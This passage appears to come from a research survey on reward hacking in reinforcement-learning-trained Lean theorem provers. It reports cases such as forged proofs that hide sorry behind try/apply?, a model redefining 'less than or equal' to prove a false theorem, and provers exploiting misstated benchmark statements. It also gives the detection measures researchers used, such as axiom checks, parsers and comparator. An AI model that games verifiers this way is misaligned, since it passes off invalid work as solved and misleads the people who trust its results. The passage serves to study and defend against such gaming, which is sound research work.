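*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) measured how often the smaller prover used the exploit. Vamshi and Yang ran the prover on 659 PutnamBench problems with Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. They then used `#print axioms` to check every proof that compiled and passed a text search for `sorry`. The table compares ordinary sampling with a tree search that breaks the problem into steps.

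| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Depended on `sorryAx` | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With ordinary sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added one valid solution and four invalid ones. The tree search favoured branches where more proofs compiled, so an invalid proof that compiled could also lead to more searching in its branch. But with 128 attempts, the share of invalid solutions was almost the same with and without the search (43% and 44%). Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the exploit to the search.

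One of their examples shows how `try` can become part of a forged proof. In simplified form, the model wrote:

```lean
(try omega) <;>
(try simp_all) <;>
(try apply?)
```

The first two tactics are legitimate attempts to close the goal. If they fail, `apply?` closes it with a hidden `sorry`. Kevin's early models did much the same by writing code that caught a crash in their own kernel and ran the reference program instead. In both cases, the fallback earns the reward, and `try` only ensures that the program or proof reaches it. When Vamshi and Yang removed the `apply?` branch, the proof no longer compiled.

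They found no such dependence in proofs from a Goedel or a Kimina prover, so the exploit was not common to all provers of the period. The results also don't show at which stage of training DeepSeek's prover learned it. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues had repeatedly fine-tuned a prover on its own accepted proofs, a method called *expert iteration*. If the checker accepted invalid proofs at that stage, fine-tuning would have reinforced them, just as reinforcement learning would.

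A later prover gamed its reward by changing the text around the theorem, and this time the researchers caught it during training. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter model. The reward required a proof to compile and to leave the target theorem unchanged, but the model could edit the rest of the file because many proofs need helper lemmas or extra library notation. Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems jumped, and the team found that the model was cheating by changing the editable text.

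A short example shows how this can work:

```lean
instance : LE Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩

theorem too_good (n : Nat) : n + 1 ≤ n := trivial
```

The first line redefines "less than or equal to" for natural numbers so that it always holds. The theorem looks like a false claim about numbers, but under the new definition it is true, and `trivial` proves it. The proof needs no suspicious axiom, so `#print axioms` would not reveal the trick. The closest case in code generation is when Qwen3-4B replaced the function that ran its tests.

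The LongCat team added a parser that searches the file for cheating components, then resumed training from step 80. They compared the gaming model with the repaired one on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Gaming model, step 100 (%) | Repaired model, step 96 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's check | 97.9 | 69.8 |
| Lean's check and the theorem check | 97.6 | 68.6 |
| Both checks and the new parser | 27.9 | 48.7 |

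The new parser rejected 71% of the gaming model's proofs that had passed the older checks, and 29% of the repaired model's. That 29% could include both leftover cheating and harmless code that the parser forbids. The repaired model also wrote many more proofs that passed every check, so the loophole had affected training as well as measurement, leading the gaming model to cheat on problems it could have learned to solve.

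Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe other loopholes that a prover could use, but they do not report a prover using them. If a benchmark file states the target theorem with `sorry` as its proof, later code can cite that theorem as if it were proved. They recommend Lean's `proof_wanted` command instead, which states a theorem without letting later code cite it. Later code can also cite an axiom in the problem file without proving it, and their checker found 199 uses of axioms or `sorry` in DeepSeek's released version of ProverBench. The `native_decide` tactic is another risk because it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`.

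Even a strict binary check depends on the version of Lean that runs it. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Security researchers found the bug, rather than a prover in training, but training with an affected version would have rewarded a prover for the same trick.

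### Misstated theorems

A program can hard-code the answers to a few tests because the tests cover only those inputs. A theorem such as `and_flip` covers every `p` and `q`, so a prover has no short list of answers to memorize. If a theorem has finitely many cases, checking each one is a valid proof. But if the Lean statement differs from the intended problem, a prover can earn the full reward without solving that problem.

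A formal statement's assumptions can contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can prove the statement whatever its conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, that concerned the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period. But Lean's definition counts 0 as a period of every sequence, so the assumption was false for any positive period.

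DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appears to have solved a MiniF2F problem by using an error in its formal statement. Thomas Zhu reported on Lean Zulip that the problem, `mathd_algebra_275`, was wrongly translated and that the prover had solved it with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`, so that the prover must derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Zhu suggested that the model may have learned to recognize and exploit translation errors during reinforcement learning, but one proof cannot establish that. One could test this by planting contradictory assumptions in new problems and counting how often the prover tries to derive a contradiction before and after training.

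A prover can use a faulty statement without gaming the reward. Aristotle solved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. It proved the theorem it was given, and the easy proof exposed the mistake. Rewarding such proofs still teaches the model something different from what the designer wanted, whether or not the model detected the error.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues scanned 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. Their tools raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of them were real defects, though these totals may count the same defect more than once because some problems appear in several versions. Half of the proven defects were the axioms and placeholders in ProverBench. In 79 findings, the tools found values that made the theorem false.

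False statements are a particular problem for error-graded rewards. No proof of a false statement can pass, so a binary reward gives every valid verdict a score of 0, and the statement has no effect under ordinary GRPO. An error-graded reward can still favour one failure over another, so the model keeps training on a statement it should have rejected, learning which failures are mildest. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 defective, unprovable statements, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two.

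Many training pipelines remove these theorems for another reason. The LongCat team used only problems its model had solved at least once but not every time, and Ren and colleagues also chose problems their model could solve. This filter removes false theorems, as long as the checker has not accepted a forged proof. It does not remove theorems that are too weak or have contradictory assumptions. It also removes the very hard theorems for which designers would want error grades.

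### Which guards a prover can adopt

**Similarity to a reference.** PPOCoder rewarded programs that resembled a known solution, partly to discourage trivial code. Provers need this reward less because Lean can check a proof completely. Any valid proof is as good as the reference, so a similarity score would penalize correct alternatives. On failed attempts, it could reward a model for copying the reference proof's structure without its difficult steps.

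Ren and colleagues used a related guard early in training. Their model first planned a proof as a series of lemmas, and the reward penalized final proofs that left some out. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. The guard compares the proof with the model's own plan, so it doesn't require a reference proof. A model could satisfy it by planning only trivial lemmas, although a binary reward for the complete proof would limit the benefit of doing so.

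Similarity is more useful for the theorem statement, which the prover should not be able to change. Comparator checks the finished proof against a trusted copy of the statement, so it would catch the altered definition in `too_good`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that comparator misses some faults, including the `apply?` bug. They also recommend a patched version of Lean and an axiom check, and they want the reward to use the strictest available verification. If only the final benchmark uses it, the model can still learn to exploit these faults in training.

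None of these checks shows that the statement means what its author intended. The audit tool *ProofGate* therefore checks for axioms and banned tactics, tries to disprove the statement, and scores how well the statement matches the original problem. Its developers applied it to published proofs from DeepSeek and Kimina provers. Trying to disprove a statement can expose a false theorem but not one that is true but too weak, so the tool still needs the matching score, which brings back the risk of an unreliable judge.

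**KL penalty.** A prover can use this without any changes, but it offers little protection against mild failure. According to the formula given for CompCoder, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Take the grades −0.6 for a failed tactic and −0.3 for an open goal, and a weight of 0.04, as in Kim and Yun's experiments. On a theorem that the prover cannot solve, hidden failures would become

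$$e^{0.3/0.04} = e^{7.5} \approx 1{,}800$$

times as common relative to open ones. Training would normally stop long before this point, but the penalty clearly doesn't remove the incentive. Provers already write `try` often, so the trick doesn't require unusual text either.

The LongCat team trained without a KL penalty because the usual way of estimating it biases the update. They did not test whether a penalty would have prevented the cheating. Repairing the checker was more direct, since a penalty strong enough to suppress a rewarded trick would probably also slow the learning of valid proofs.

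RLAssist could change only punctuation, so it could not delete statements. A prover can be restricted in a similar way by letting it write only the proof and inserting the theorem automatically. This works well for short proofs, but banning helper lemmas would make hard theorems harder to prove. With the same limit of 32 attempts, LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 10.4% of PutnamBench when it wrote whole proofs and 28.9% when it could first write a sketch made of lemmas.

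Sketches also complicate a ban on `sorry`, because the model uses it to mark lemmas it has yet to prove. The LongCat team accepts a sketch if it compiles with these gaps and leaves the theorem unchanged. A sketch with one unproved lemma that repeats the theorem would meet both conditions. A designer who rewards sketches separately therefore also has to check that the lemmas are easier than the theorem, or give the reward only once the model proves them. For finished proofs, allowing helper lemmas and inspecting the final theorem and its axioms is safer than listing every forbidden edit.

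One way to limit gaming is to give partial credit only to attempts that also succeed. CCrepairBench rewarded compilation only when the judge also found a genuine fix, and Leanabell-Prover-V2 tried its finer rewards only on proofs that passed. Provers can adopt this rule easily because Lean checks whether each proof passes. The rule removes the reward for `skip`, truncation and hidden failures, but it gives up the main purpose of error grading, which is to provide a signal when every attempt fails.

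The rule doesn't prevent all gaming. Suppose eight proofs all pass and one earns an extra 0.1 for its style. GRPO gives that proof an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only one of the eight to pass. If the bonus rewards using more tactics, the model will learn to pad proofs it can already write. Leaving out groups in which every proof passes, as Leanabell-Prover-V2 does, prevents this case.

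Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to be safe for failed proofs only if they all end with the same potential, which makes their bonuses add up to the same total. If GRPO uses only that total, a group in which every proof fails again provides no signal. If the final potential can vary, the incentive to do nothing may return. For example, if the potential is minus the number of open goals, `skip` leaves one goal open in `and_flip` and scores 0. A proof that gets stuck after `constructor` leaves two open and scores −1, even though `constructor` is the right first step.

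A designer who still wants to grade failures can measure how much the model exploits the grading. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on deliberately weakened checkers, using tasks other than theorem proving, while an exact checker scored every output. In every repeat of the experiment, training on one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the model exploited a second lenient checker even more. Prover developers could do the same with Lean by plotting the graded reward next to the share of proofs that pass the strict check. If only the graded reward rises, they should look for truncated proofs, `try` and useless tactics.

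Another option is to give the prover easier theorems and keep the reward binary. Ren and colleagues had a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, break difficult theorems into smaller ones and added these to the prover's training problems during expert iteration. A prover that can prove only part of a long theorem then earns full credit for that part, while an unfinished proof still earns nothing. StepCoder similarly made programming tasks easier by supplying most of the solution at first. The prover cannot choose trivial subgoals for itself if another model writes them, but that model may still write subgoals that are false or useless for the original theorem.
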